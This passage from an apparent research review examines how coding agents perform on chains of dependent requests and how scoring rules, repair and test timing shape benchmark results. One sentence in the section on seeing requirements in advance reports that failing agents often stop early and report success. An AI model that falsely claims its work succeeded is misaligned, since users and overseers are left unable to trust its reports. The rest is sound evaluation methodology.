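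Three of the five models scored lower with the joined prompt than with the conversation, even though the joined prompt gave them everything in advance. A model's score on a joined prompt is therefore not a safe upper bound on what it would achieve over several rounds, at least when the work is this large. The descriptions for a Mini task average about 2,700 words, and the human solutions edit 15 files.

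There is weaker evidence that the document is harder for agents. Across all five models, agents passed 160 of 400 pull requests in the conversation and 149 with the document, but individual projects account for much of the difference. GPT-5.2 Chat passed nine fewer with the document, and seven of them come from the two tasks on one project, Moto. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini passed four more with the document, but only because of its results on pandas, a data analysis library, where it passed 12 with the document and 5 in the conversation.

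Two models also ran on the larger Lite set of 276 pull requests. Gemini 3 Flash passed 101 in the conversation and 89 with the document. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini passed 71 in the conversation and 69 with the document, so it no longer did better with the document.

### What else differed between the conversation and the document?

The joined setting adds a planning step. Before writing any code, the agent must get a plan from a separate planning agent and then follow it step by step. A plan should help with a long document, but a mistake in it can spread to every change. Shastry and colleagues also ran the Lite set with Aider, which has no planning agent. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini passed 28 pull requests in the conversation and 35 with the document, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 33 and 32. The document's disadvantage largely disappears, but Aider is also worse than OpenHands at condensing a long transcript,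 which probably lowers its conversation scores. The Aider runs therefore can't show whether planning caused the disadvantage.

Pooling the budget could raise or lower scores. The agent can use cycles saved on an easy change for a hard one, or it can use up the pool on one hard change and neglect the rest. Lower spending doesn't explain the lower scores, since running the document cost between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much per task as running the conversation for every model on the Mini set.

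The timing of the tests may matter more. In the conversation, the harness tests each pull request right after the agent has worked on it. With the document, the score depends on the final code, so one late mistake can fail many pull requests at once. This seems to have happened to GPT-5.2 Chat on Moto, where only 43% of the tests for existing behaviour passed with the document, compared with 99% in the conversation. One or two serious faults, such as a module that no longer loads, could cause a drop that large. Running the full set of tests on the conversation's final code as well would make the two settings comparable.

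Despite their name, only 48.7% of the chains contain interdependent pull requests. Shastry and colleagues count a pair as interdependent if the later change uses a class that the earlier one added, modified or deleted, or edits lines that the earlier one wrote. They found such links too rare to use as a criterion for selecting tasks. By this measure, more than half of the chains are sets of independent changes made around the same time, and joining them removes no correction or migration. The scores therefore mostly measure how agents cope with a large batch of work. Shastry and colleagues don't report separate scores for the interdependent chains, which would reveal more about the effect of joining dependent instructions.

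### Agents that work on the wrong issue

Shastry and colleagues also examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45 failed pull requests in the conversational setting to see why agents fail. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the records and gave each failure one label. It labelled 20 of them (44%) as "solving previous issues", meaning the agent worked on an earlier pull request instead of the current one. It attributed nine to incorrect implementations and six to the agent running out of budget.

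In one pandas task, the third pull request was meant to fix crashes on certain inputs in `json_normalize`, a function that turns nested data into a table. The first pull request had concerned a different feature, `NamedAgg`. While working on the third, the agent saw leftover test output showing that the `NamedAgg` tests passed. It concluded that `NamedAgg` was its current assignment, rewrote that feature and never fixed `json_normalize`.

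An isolated task can't produce this mistake because it has no earlier requests. But the harness contributed to the mistake by showing old test results without making clear which request they belonged to. The label may also cover more sensible behaviour. Tests from earlier pull requests still apply, so an agent that left one failing may have good reason to return to it. Shastry and colleagues added this label to an existing list specifically for their sequential settings, and they don't report having people check the model's labels. The 44% suggests that confusion between requests is common for this agent in this harness. They didn't do the same analysis for the joined document, so the labels can't explain why some models scored lower on it.

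### Does seeing everything in advance help on other benchmarks?

Feng and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage for the joined form, on tasks that meet more of the conditions for equivalence. Later rounds add requirements without withdrawing any, and the final tests are the same however the requirements arrive. All 12 models did worst when given every requirement upfront. Across the models, agents completed 40.3% of tasks in that setting, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when a simulated user also reported failures.

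The amount of work is unlikely to explain this result, because 33 of the 61 tasks have only two stages and the reference solutions change 338 lines on average. The number of turns is a more likely reason. An agent given all the requirements upfront gets one turn, while an agent given them in stages gets a turn for every request. Zeng and colleagues observed that failing agents often stop early and report success, and a further request sends such an agent back to its code. The staged requests also leave out whatever already works, which hints at what is missing. A fairer comparison would give the upfront agent the same number of turns, with a neutral message such as "check your work" in place of each new requirement.

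Two other studies found the opposite. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from single-turn benchmarks and had a simulated user open with a vague request and reveal the requirements gradually. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% with the full specification and 26.7% with the gradual version, and GPT 5.5 solved 48.0% and 24.7%. Part of that gap comes from information the agent never received, since about 12% of the labels a model assigned to failures were for requirements the simulated user never mentioned. With a simpler simulated user, who explained the requirements when asked, both models solved only 29.3%, so the elaborate user accounts for just a small part of the drop.

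In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) compared the two forms over much longer series. They turned each of 20 machine learning papers into about 60 coding requests, then compared the resulting code with code from an agent that received the whole paper at the start. Code written from the whole paper scored higher on a combined measure of faithfulness to the paper and reuse of earlier modules for 16 of the 20 papers with Claude Code and 14 with Codex.

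These results may be compatible with those of Feng and colleagues. Agents in that benchmark mostly received a few precise additions, while agents in these two studies had to work out the target from vague or scattered messages. In the study by Yan and colleagues, only about two thirds of the graded components were explicit in the requests, whereas all of them were in the paper.

Yan and colleagues also come closest to measuring how much it helps an agent to know the final design in advance. They measured what share of the functions and classes provided by standalone modules was used by the code that tied the system together. With Codex, the share was 29% when the agent had the whole paper and 15% when the design emerged over time. With Claude Code, it was 30% and 15%. Codex implemented the individual components almost equally faithfully in both forms (3.25 and 3.24 out of 4), so missing information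 about the components is unlikely to explain its drop in reuse. More likely, reuse dropped because an agent that learns the design late often writes new code alongside the old, while one that knows the final system can build early modules to fit it.

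## How do errors multiply along a chain, and how should a chain be scored?

An agent can score much lower on a dependent chain than on the same requests as isolated tasks, even if its earlier code never gets in its way. Under fail-stop scoring, a chain ends at its first failed round and all later rounds count as zero, so one failure costs every round after it. Suppose an agent passes each round with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before. Over $n$ rounds, its chance of completing the chain and its average fail-stop score $F$ are

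$$p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k = \frac{p(1-p^n)}{n(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and ten rounds, the agent completes 35% of chains and has an average fail-stop score of 0.59, compared with 0.90 on isolated tasks. Later rounds are no harder than earlier ones in this model, so a gap of that size is not evidence that building on its own code lowers the agent's success rate in each round.

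The continuation rate is more informative. It is the share of chains that pass a round, out of those that passed every earlier round. If $c_k$ is the continuation rate of round $k$, the share of chains that pass every round through round $k$ is $s_k = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k$. In the example, $s_k$ falls from 0.90 to 0.35 while $c_k$ stays at 0.9.

A steady continuation rate can look like an accelerating collapse in real results too. Shen and colleagues report pass rates of 46.7% in round 1, 21.3% in round 5 and 7.7% in round 10. The continuation rate is about 0.82 per round over both intervals. Each agent's own rate may still fall with depth, because the figures pool 13 agents and the weaker ones drop out early, which can hide such a fall. The round 10 figure also covers only the longer tasks.

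### When rounds or chains differ in difficulty

If the pass rate falls steadily from 0.99 in round 1 to 0.81 in round 10, the average is still 0.90. The agent completes 34% of chains, almost the same as before, but its fail-stop score rises to 0.70 because most failures come late. If the hard rounds come first and the pass rate climbs from 0.81 to 0.99, the agent still completes 34% of chains, but its fail-stop score is only 0.48. A designer can thus change the score by 22 points by moving the hard rounds.

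In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) criticise the common argument that a language model with a fixed error rate per word must almost always get long outputs wrong. In their model, a few key decisions carry most of the risk, and success depends on how many of those there are. If their number stops growing, a longer output is hardly riskier. For a coding chain, this would mean that the choice of how to store dates matters more than five routine additions to the code, and that the number of rounds is a poor measure of length.

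When some chains are harder than others, the continuation rate can also rise over the rounds even though no chain gets easier. Suppose half the chains are easy, with a pass rate of 0.98 in every round, and half are hard, with 0.82. The average in round 1 is still 0.90, but the agent now completes 48% of chains. The continuation rate rises from 0.90 in round 1 to 0.95 in round 10 because the chains that survive are mostly the easy ones. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) describes the same effect in medicine. If half the patients carry an unknown genetic risk, the group's death rate falls over time even though each patient's own risk stays constant, because those at high risk die first.

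A flat or rising continuation rate therefore doesn't show that agents cope well with their own earlier code. Running each chain more than once helps detect differences in difficulty between chains. In the example, two attempts at the same chain both succeed 34% of the time. If every chain had the same 48% chance of completion, both attempts would succeed only 23% of the time.

### When agents can repair broken code

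An agent may also repair in round 4 what it broke in round 3. A simple model treats the code after each round as either working, meaning that it passes all cumulative tests, or broken. Let $a$ be the chance that a round starting from working code leaves it working, and $r$ the chance that a round starting from broken code ends with working code. The share of chains with working code after round $k$ is

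$$w_k = a\,w_{k-1} + r\,(1-w_{k-1}), \qquad\text{which tends to}\qquad w^* = \frac{r}{1-a+r}.$$

With $r = 0$, every failure is permanent, and with $r = a$, earlier failures make no difference. For $a = 0.9$, the long-run share of working code is 50% if $r = 0.1$ and 83% if $r = 0.5$. This share depends only on the ratio of $1-a$ to $r$, so halving the rate of new failures raises it as much as doubling the rate of repair.

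*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how a failure affects the next round. Ten agents worked through 73 series of requests, each extending one feature of a real project over 2 to 10 rounds. The agents kept their session and workspace, never saw the hidden test results and had to continue from their own code after a failure. They passed the tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of rounds after a passed round and 22.6% after a failed one. The earlier failure cannot explain all of this difference, because hard features and weak agents are overrepresented after failures.

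The 22.6% also overstates repair. Agents passed 62.7% of first rounds, and the series average 3.6 rounds. With $a = 0.702$ and $r = 0.226$, the model predicts working code at the end of about 46% of series, compared with about 25% if there were no repair. The actual share that passed the final test of the whole feature was 28.5%. That test may be stricter than the tests of single rounds, but more likely, agents often got the newest request right while an older fault stayed in the code. Wang and colleagues also found that in 94.9% of the rounds that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error.

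Whether an agent notices a fault depends on the kind of fault. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses two broken states with separate recovery rates, one for errors that the software reports when it runs a call and one for errors that run silently. In the order example, an export that crashes is a visible fault, and a filter that drops the last day is a silent one. Suppose that $a = 0.9$, that new faults are split evenly between the two kinds, and that an agent repairs 80% of visible faults but only 5% of silent ones in each round. In the long run, the code works 48% of the time, and silent faults account for nearly all the rest. If every fault were visible, the code would work 89% of the time.

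There is some direct evidence that agents rarely act on signs of trouble. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample leaves out any run that a repair saved, the figures can't give a value for $r$.

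The two-state model also assumes that only the current state matters and that the rates don't change along the chain. A latent defect violates the first assumption because it passes the tests in its own round, so the code counts as working, but causes a failure later. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows how to check such assumptions on recorded runs. It compares a model that uses only the current state with one that also uses the previous state, and tests whether the predicted times to success match the observed ones. The paper validates the method only on simulated agent frameworks and leaves SWE-bench runs for later work.

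### Compounding errors in imitation learning

The theory of compounding errors is older than language-model agents. In imitation learning, a system learns to copy an expert's actions from demonstrations, for example to steer a car in a racing game. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed why low error on the demonstrations doesn't guarantee good driving. If the system errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$, rather than $T\epsilon$. This is because a single mistake can take the car off the road, a situation missing from the demonstrations, and the system may then err at every remaining step.

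This is a worst case that depends on mistakes being hard to undo. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the extra cost by $uT\epsilon$. Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the system itself gets into. If the expert can get the car back on the road within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the race is, and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. If the expert can't undo the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that learning from recordings can also give linear growth with a different training objective, provided the expert always acts the same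 way in the same situation and the system uses one policy for all steps.

A reference-state test corresponds to measuring error in situations the expert reaches, and a dependent chain corresponds to measuring error in situations the agent itself creates. Under the theory, agents can do much worse on the chain, but the theory doesn't predict how much worse coding agents will do.

Fail-stop scoring makes every failure unrecoverable by definition. An agent that fails 1% of rounds independently loses about 0.5 rounds of credit on a ten-round chain and 2.0 on a twenty-round chain, nearly four times as much for twice the length. This quadratic growth comes from the scoring rule, so it isn't evidence that agents can't recover, which can only be tested with chains that continue after a failure.

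### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The constant pass rate has a counterpart for single long tasks. METR, a research organisation, ran agents on 170 tasks and plotted their success against the time humans needed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

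The constant-hazard model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that the task length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50%. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 (15 minutes to 59 minutes). The model fitted human results less well. Humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord noted that better error correction could explain this, as could averaging over people of different ability.

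In February 2026, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/\lambda)^k\}$, where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls during the task if $k < 1$. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans, and every model's estimate was significantly below 1. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than a half-life predicts, and worse on short ones.

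But the fitted curve can't establish that either, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern as a mix of easy and hard chains. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can reproduce any Weibull curve with $k$ up to 1. Repeated runs can help distinguish the explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task with the same difficulty per minute. If the hazard rises during a task, both one-hour runs succeed more often than the single two-hour run does.

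Zhao applied this to METR's repeated runs and found no sign of a falling hazard. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, and for three of the five models that could be analysed in the newer one. This conclusion also assumes that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task of the same kind.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of small sums in which each step uses the previous result, and found it false. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 cut success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt explain most of the loss for Qwen and about half for gpt-oss. This may also apply to concatenated prompts, though the tasks involved no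 coding.

A dependent chain largely avoids this problem. The agent doesn't see later instructions, so unless the harness reveals the number of rounds, its first five rounds are the same whether the chain has five rounds or fifteen. Cumulative tests after each round also show when the agent first failed. Chains still differ in difficulty, so a designer has to run each one more than once to learn whether the risk of failure changes with depth.

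### One chain under different scoring rules

Suppose the order series grows to six rounds and an agent attempts it three times. Cumulative tests run after every round, and the agent continues after a failure. In attempt A, it breaks the export in round 3 and repairs it in round 4. In attempt B, it first fails in round 5 and never recovers. In attempt C, it leaves out a column in round 1 and adds it in round 2.

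| | Rounds passed | Mean over rounds | Turns passed before first failure | Fail-stop score | Chain completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.83 | 2 | 0.33 | No |
| Attempt B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.67 | No |
| Attempt C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Best of three, round by round | 1 to 6 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.67 | No |

Fail-stop scoring ranks B first, although B is the only attempt that ends with broken code. The mean over rounds ranks B last. A developer who inspects every version before using it might prefer B because it stayed correct longest, while one who cares only about the final program would prefer A or C. Full completion gives all three attempts zero, the same score it would give an agent that failed every round.

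The last row shows how scoring the best of several attempts can mislead. If the agent continues after failures and a benchmark credits each round that any attempt passed, the combined score can be perfect even though no single attempt passed every round. Fail-stop scoring prevents this because each attempt's passed rounds form an unbroken run from the start, so the combined score is that of the longest run. Shen and colleagues use this fail-stop version with four attempts.

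Extra attempts can still raise the score substantially. In the ten-round example with $p = 0.9$, taking the best of four independent attempts would raise the score from 0.59 to 0.94 and the share of chains completed from 35% to 82%. Real attempts gain less because a chain that is hard on one attempt is also hard on the others. Shen and colleagues compare the best of four attempts on the chain with a single attempt at the reference-state test, and they report a gap of 22 to 40 points for most agents. Compounding widens this gap, but the extra attempts narrow it.

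They also divide the share of rounds that all four attempts passed by the share that at least one passed. This ratio drops from 67% in round 1 to 20% in round 5, and they conclude that consistency suffers more than capability. But the ratio would drop from 66% to 13% even if the pass rate stayed at 0.9 in every round and the attempts were independent, so the drop doesn't show that agents become less consistent as the chain goes on.

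Turns passed, the main measure in Sobal and colleagues, has no fixed upper limit if chains can be any length. On a very long chain its average is $p/(1-p)$, which is 4 for $p = 0.8$, 9 for $p = 0.9$ and 49 for $p = 0.98$. It can distinguish strong agents that would all look nearly perfect on isolated tasks, but it also makes modest changes look dramatic, which matters for claims such as their 12-fold gain from retries with test feedback. When chains differ in length, turns passed gives longer chains more weight, while the fail-stop score weights all chains equally.

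### What to do after a failed round

A benchmark can stop the chain after a failure, let the agent continue from its broken code, or replace that code with a correct version. The choice changes the score even if the agent's ability stays the same. For an agent that keeps working code working in 90% of rounds, the two-state model gives these averages over ten rounds:

| After a failed round | Average score |
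|---|---|
| Stop | 0.59 |
| Continue, with a 10% chance of repair per round | 0.68 |
| Continue, with a 50% chance of repair per round | 0.84 |
| Restore correct code | 0.90 |

Stopping a chain at the first failure measures how long an agent can keep a program correct. Shen and colleagues chose this method because a later failure could come from poor maintenance, weak repair or a difficult new instruction, and it would be hard to tell which. However, the benchmark then provides no information about the remaining rounds or about repair.

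Continuing a chain after a failed round measures maintenance and repair together, and the result depends on what the agent learns about its failure. In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of help: the user explains how to fix the failed round, points out the faulty behaviour, says only whether the round passed, or says nothing. They tested only the last, so their repair rates would probably be higher with more help. Some instructions also stop making sense when the code is broken, such as a request to speed up an export that doesn't run.

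Restoring correct code shows how an agent handles each instruction without errors carried over from earlier rounds, and it allows every round to be tested. If the designer restores the code only after failures, the agent works on its own design until the first failure and on someone else's afterward. The score then mixes two conditions that should be reported separately.

If the budget allows, continuing after a failure without feedback yields the most useful data. Evaluators can still compute the fail-stop score, turns passed and continuation rates by ignoring everything after the first failure, but if they stop the chain there, they have no data on the later rounds.

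### How much evidence a set of chains provides

Testing more rounds of the same chain adds less information than testing new chains, because rounds in one chain share a project, a workspace and the agent's early decisions. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with the design effect,

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\text{deff}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of rounds, $m$ the average number per chain, and $\rho$ the correlation between rounds of the same chain. The benchmark of Shen and colleagues has 26 chains and 227 rounds, so $m$ is about 8.7. If $\rho$ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.3 and the 227 rounds would carry as much information as 68 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on a score of 50% would be 12 points instead of 6.5. Fail-stop scoring makes the correlation stronger, since one failure sets all later rounds to zero. It is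 simplest to compute one score per chain and base the margin of error on how much the 26 scores vary. Repeated attempts make each of those scores more precise, but there are still only 26 chains.

Completion rates are especially uncertain. Shen and colleagues' two best rates, 42.3% and 38.5%, represent 11 and 10 chains out of 26, each with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Comparing agents chain by chain is more sensitive, because a hard chain lowers both agents' scores and its difficulty largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Sobal and colleagues do this by giving every configuration the same 20 scenarios and testing the paired differences.

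Late rounds provide the least evidence. With a continuation rate of 0.82 per round, only about four of 26 chains would reach round 10 under fail-stop scoring, even if all of them were long enough. A single chain would then change the measured continuation rate at that round by 25 percentage points.

A chain designed to end after round 5 hasn't failed round 6, so short chains need separate treatment. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves, the standard method in medical trials for patients who leave a study early. For coding chains, this means estimating each continuation rate only from the chains that attempt that round, then multiplying the rates. Suppose ten chains pass five rounds, five of them end there by design, and four of the other five pass round 6. The estimate for round 6 is 80%, whereas dividing by all ten chains would give 40%. The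 method assumes that the short chains would have passed later rounds at the same rate as the long ones, which is doubtful if designers write longer chains for easier projects. Pass rates by round are therefore hard to judge unless the benchmark also reports how many chains attempted each round.

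## How much worse do agents do on their own code than on a correct starting point?

Agents pass far fewer rounds when they start from their own earlier code than when they start from correct code. Most of the loss comes from code that already fails earlier tests. In the best comparisons so far, agents whose code passes those tests lose about five points or none. Most agents on Shen and colleagues' EvoCode-Bench lose more, 22 to 40 points, even though they never continue after a failed round, but much or all of that loss may come from the scoring.

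### How EvoCode-Bench makes the comparison

Shen and colleagues ran 13 models in one harness, Terminus-2, on 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total. In the dependent chain, an agent keeps the same session and the same container, which holds its files and software, from the first round to the last. After each round, cumulative tests check only what the software does when run, so an agent can pass with a different design from the reference solution. Every task includes at least one correction of earlier behaviour and one request that overturns an earlier assumption.

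In one 15-round task, the user asks for `dpipe`, a Go command-line program that reads, checks and transforms CSV files and always writes identical output for the same data. Round 3 corrects two of its numerical methods. The program also records checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. It keeps them in separate files until round 5, when the user asks for a different kind of checksum (BLAKE2b) stored in a central list, the manifest. In round 10, the user replaces the manifest's `blake2b` field with `checksum` and `algorithm` and asks for a command that compares two manifests. The small request in round 15 changes the checksums of individual rows in snapshots, but the tests after it still cover the manifest, the corrected methods and every other requirement still in force.

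The reference-state test uses the same rounds. An agent tested on round 10 of `dpipe`, for example, starts with a correct BLAKE2b manifest from the reference solution. The two scores are

$$\text{MT@4} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\max_{a \le 4} r_{t,a,i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SR} = \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{i} s_{t,i}}{\sum_{t} N_t}.$$

Here $D$ is the set of tasks and $N_t$ is the number of rounds in task $t$. In the chain, $r_{t,a,i}$ is 1 if attempt $a$ passes round $i$ and 0 if it fails that round or failed an earlier one. In the reference-state test, $s_{t,i}$ is 1 if the agent passes round $i$ in its only attempt. MT@4 weights every task equally, while SR weights every round equally, so a 15-round task counts three times as much as a 5-round task.

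| | MT@4 (own code) | SR (reference code) | Chains completed, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2 | 63.9 | 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 17.3 | 7.9 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 46.7 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6 | 44.1 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on SR but third on MT@4, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the two designs rank agents differently. The evidence for this is weak for the top-ranked agents. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.7 on SR by about 5 rounds out of 227, with one attempt at each, and completed only two fewer chains than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also ran with high reasoning effort, while Opus 4.6 ran with its default setting.

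MiMo is the only agent with a lower SR than MT@4. It completed three whole chains but passed only 7.9% of rounds when it started from correct code. Shen and colleagues note that 60% of its chain failures came in round 1, which would explain a low MT@4 but not a low SR. A technical problem in its single-round runs may have caused the low SR.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring?

Shen and colleagues conclude that the accumulated workspace causes much of the drop. Their main evidence is that SR stays between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8 while scores on the chains keep falling, which widens the gap to 33 points by round 5 and 41 by round 8. But fail-stop scoring would widen the gap from round to round even if agents worked equally well on their own code and on correct code.

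The pass rates by round show where the chains ended. The 13 agents and 26 tasks make 338 combinations. A combination passes a round if at least one of its four attempts gets that far. Every task has at least five rounds, so the pass rates for the first five rounds cover the same 338 combinations.

| Round | Combinations that pass | Share | Continuation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 46.7% | |
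| 2 | 123 | 36.4% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 91 | 26.9% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 77 | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| 5 | 72 | 21.3% | 93.5% |

At round 5, 266 combinations score zero. In 180 of them, all four attempts had already failed in round 1, before the agent had any earlier code of its own. Only five still had a surviving attempt going into round 5. Round 1 is also unusually hard because the agent has to build the foundation of the whole system, and agents pass it less often than they pass later rounds from reference code. A round 1 failure counts against every round in the chain, but against only one round in the reference-state test.

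The continuation rates are all well above the SR of 52 to 57%, but this doesn't show that agents do better on their own code than on correct code, because the two figures aren't comparable. A continuation counts as a success if any surviving attempt passes. An agent with a 55% chance per attempt passes at least once 80% of the time with two surviving attempts and 96% of the time with four. The surviving combinations also include more strong agents and easy tasks, whereas SR averages over all combinations.

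If Claude Opus 4.7 had a 76.7% chance (its SR) of passing each round of a nine-round chain, and its own earlier code did no harm, its MT@4 would be 69 if its four attempts were independent and 33 if they always failed in the same round. By this rough calculation, the scoring alone could produce a gap of 8 to 43 points, and the actual gap of 23 points falls within that range.

The same calculation can explain why strong and weak agents differ so much more on the chains. The top three agents score 5.9 times as high as the bottom six on MT@4, but only 2.3 times as high on SR. If each group passed each round with a probability equal to its average SR, the ratio on MT@4 would be between 4.5 and 6.

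### Could agents have solved the failed rounds from correct code?

Shen and colleagues also report that 57% of the rounds agents failed in the chains were solvable from the reference state. This would be more direct evidence, but it is based on more failures than the experiment could have produced. The count includes 21,234 failed rounds, while 13 agents making four attempts at each of 227 rounds can produce at most 11,804 results, including passes. It includes 2,931 failures in round 7 alone, but only 25 tasks reach that round, so at most 1,300 attempts could have failed it. In a separate analysis of token use, they list only 54 failing trials in round 6.

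The count therefore seems to include rounds that no agent attempted because the chain had already ended. It probably also includes some attempts more than once, since the logs contain 3,657 records for 1,352 attempts, and some of those records are fragments of interrupted runs.

If most of the "failed" rounds never ran, the share of them that is solvable from correct code should be close to SR. Consistent with this, the share is 55.6% in round 3 and 59.0% in round 7, both near that round's SR. In round 1, where no earlier failure can have ended the chain, it is 15.0%. Both designs start round 1 from the same code, so the 15.0% only reflects how often another attempt succeeds where one has failed. The rise from 15% to 59% could come entirely from the growing share of rounds that never ran, though Shen and colleagues interpret it as a growing penalty for accumulated code.

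Counting only the first failed round of each attempt would remove this problem but not the effect of luck, because an agent that fails a round once might also pass it on a second try from its own code.

### What would a fair comparison look like?

For a fair comparison, the evaluator would save an agent's workspace whenever the agent has passed every round up to $k-1$. The same agent would then attempt round $k$ several times from the saved workspace and several times from the reference workspace, with the same instruction, tests and budget. It would have the same record of the earlier conversation in both cases, or none. The average difference in results between the two starting points is the effect of the agent's own code. Shen and colleagues' software already saves the workspace between rounds and can apply the reference solution, so they could run this test on the existing benchmark.

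Under fail-stop scoring, an agent enters a round only if its code passes every test still in force. Any harm from its earlier work must then come from something the tests miss, or from the transcript. In `dpipe`, for instance, an agent might write the checksum code separately in each command, which passes the round 4 tests but means it has to find and change every copy in round 5. The tests could also miss a bug. In chains that continue after a failure, the agent may also start from code that already fails tests, and the losses there are much clearer.

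### Chains that continue after a failure

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICML conference as EvoClaw and later renamed, compares how agents perform when they start from their own code and from correct code. The benchmark has 98 milestones, each a group of related changes, from seven open-source projects in five programming languages. In the continuous setting, an agent builds on its own code and receives each milestone after submitting its prerequisites, even if that work was faulty. In the independent setting, it starts every milestone from correct code. The leading models scored over 80% in the independent setting, but no model scored above 38.0% in the continuous one. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

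These scores give partial credit. For each milestone, Deng and colleagues compute

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{fixed}}{\text{required}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{fixed} + 1}{\text{fixed} + \text{broken} + 1},$$

where "required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests, "fixed" is how many of them the agent's code passes, and "broken" is the number of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

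An average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, so a single fault can sharply lower precision. If an agent passes all 17 fail-to-pass tests but an old fault makes 100 of the pass-to-pass tests (1.6%) fail, its score is 26%. While that fault remains, it apparently lowers the score of every later milestone too, however well the agent does the new work. In line with this, Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a nearly steady rate while their precision levelled off.

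Agents did somewhat worse on new work. Even with perfect precision, a score above 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%. In the continuous setting, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a recall of about 56%.

The 80% also partly reflects how Deng and colleagues built the benchmark. Annotators had a strong agent attempt each milestone from correct code and added missing details to the description when the agent failed, until the best models typically reached 80 to 90%. They also replayed whole chains to look for gaps. But a description with enough detail for an agent starting from the developers' code may still leave out something needed by an agent whose code has a different design.

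*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop with a simpler score. It used 100 chains of three to five real bugs from Python projects, 304 bugs in all, whose fixes touch overlapping code. Seven models worked on the chains, each with three ways of managing long transcripts. On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, and 36.5% when they started each one in a fresh session from the code earlier sessions had left. The rate fell in all 21 combinations of model and method.

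The share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%, which suggests that agents' own code hurts them mostly after they have failed to fix an earlier bug. The overall success rate fell from 58.9% to 36.5%, and since the first bug starts from the same code in both settings, the success rate on later bugs must have fallen by more than half. If it had fallen that much after successful fixes too, agents would have completed only about 4% of the chains. In completed chains, each later fix started from code that had passed the tests for the earlier bugs, and working from that code seems to have done little harm.

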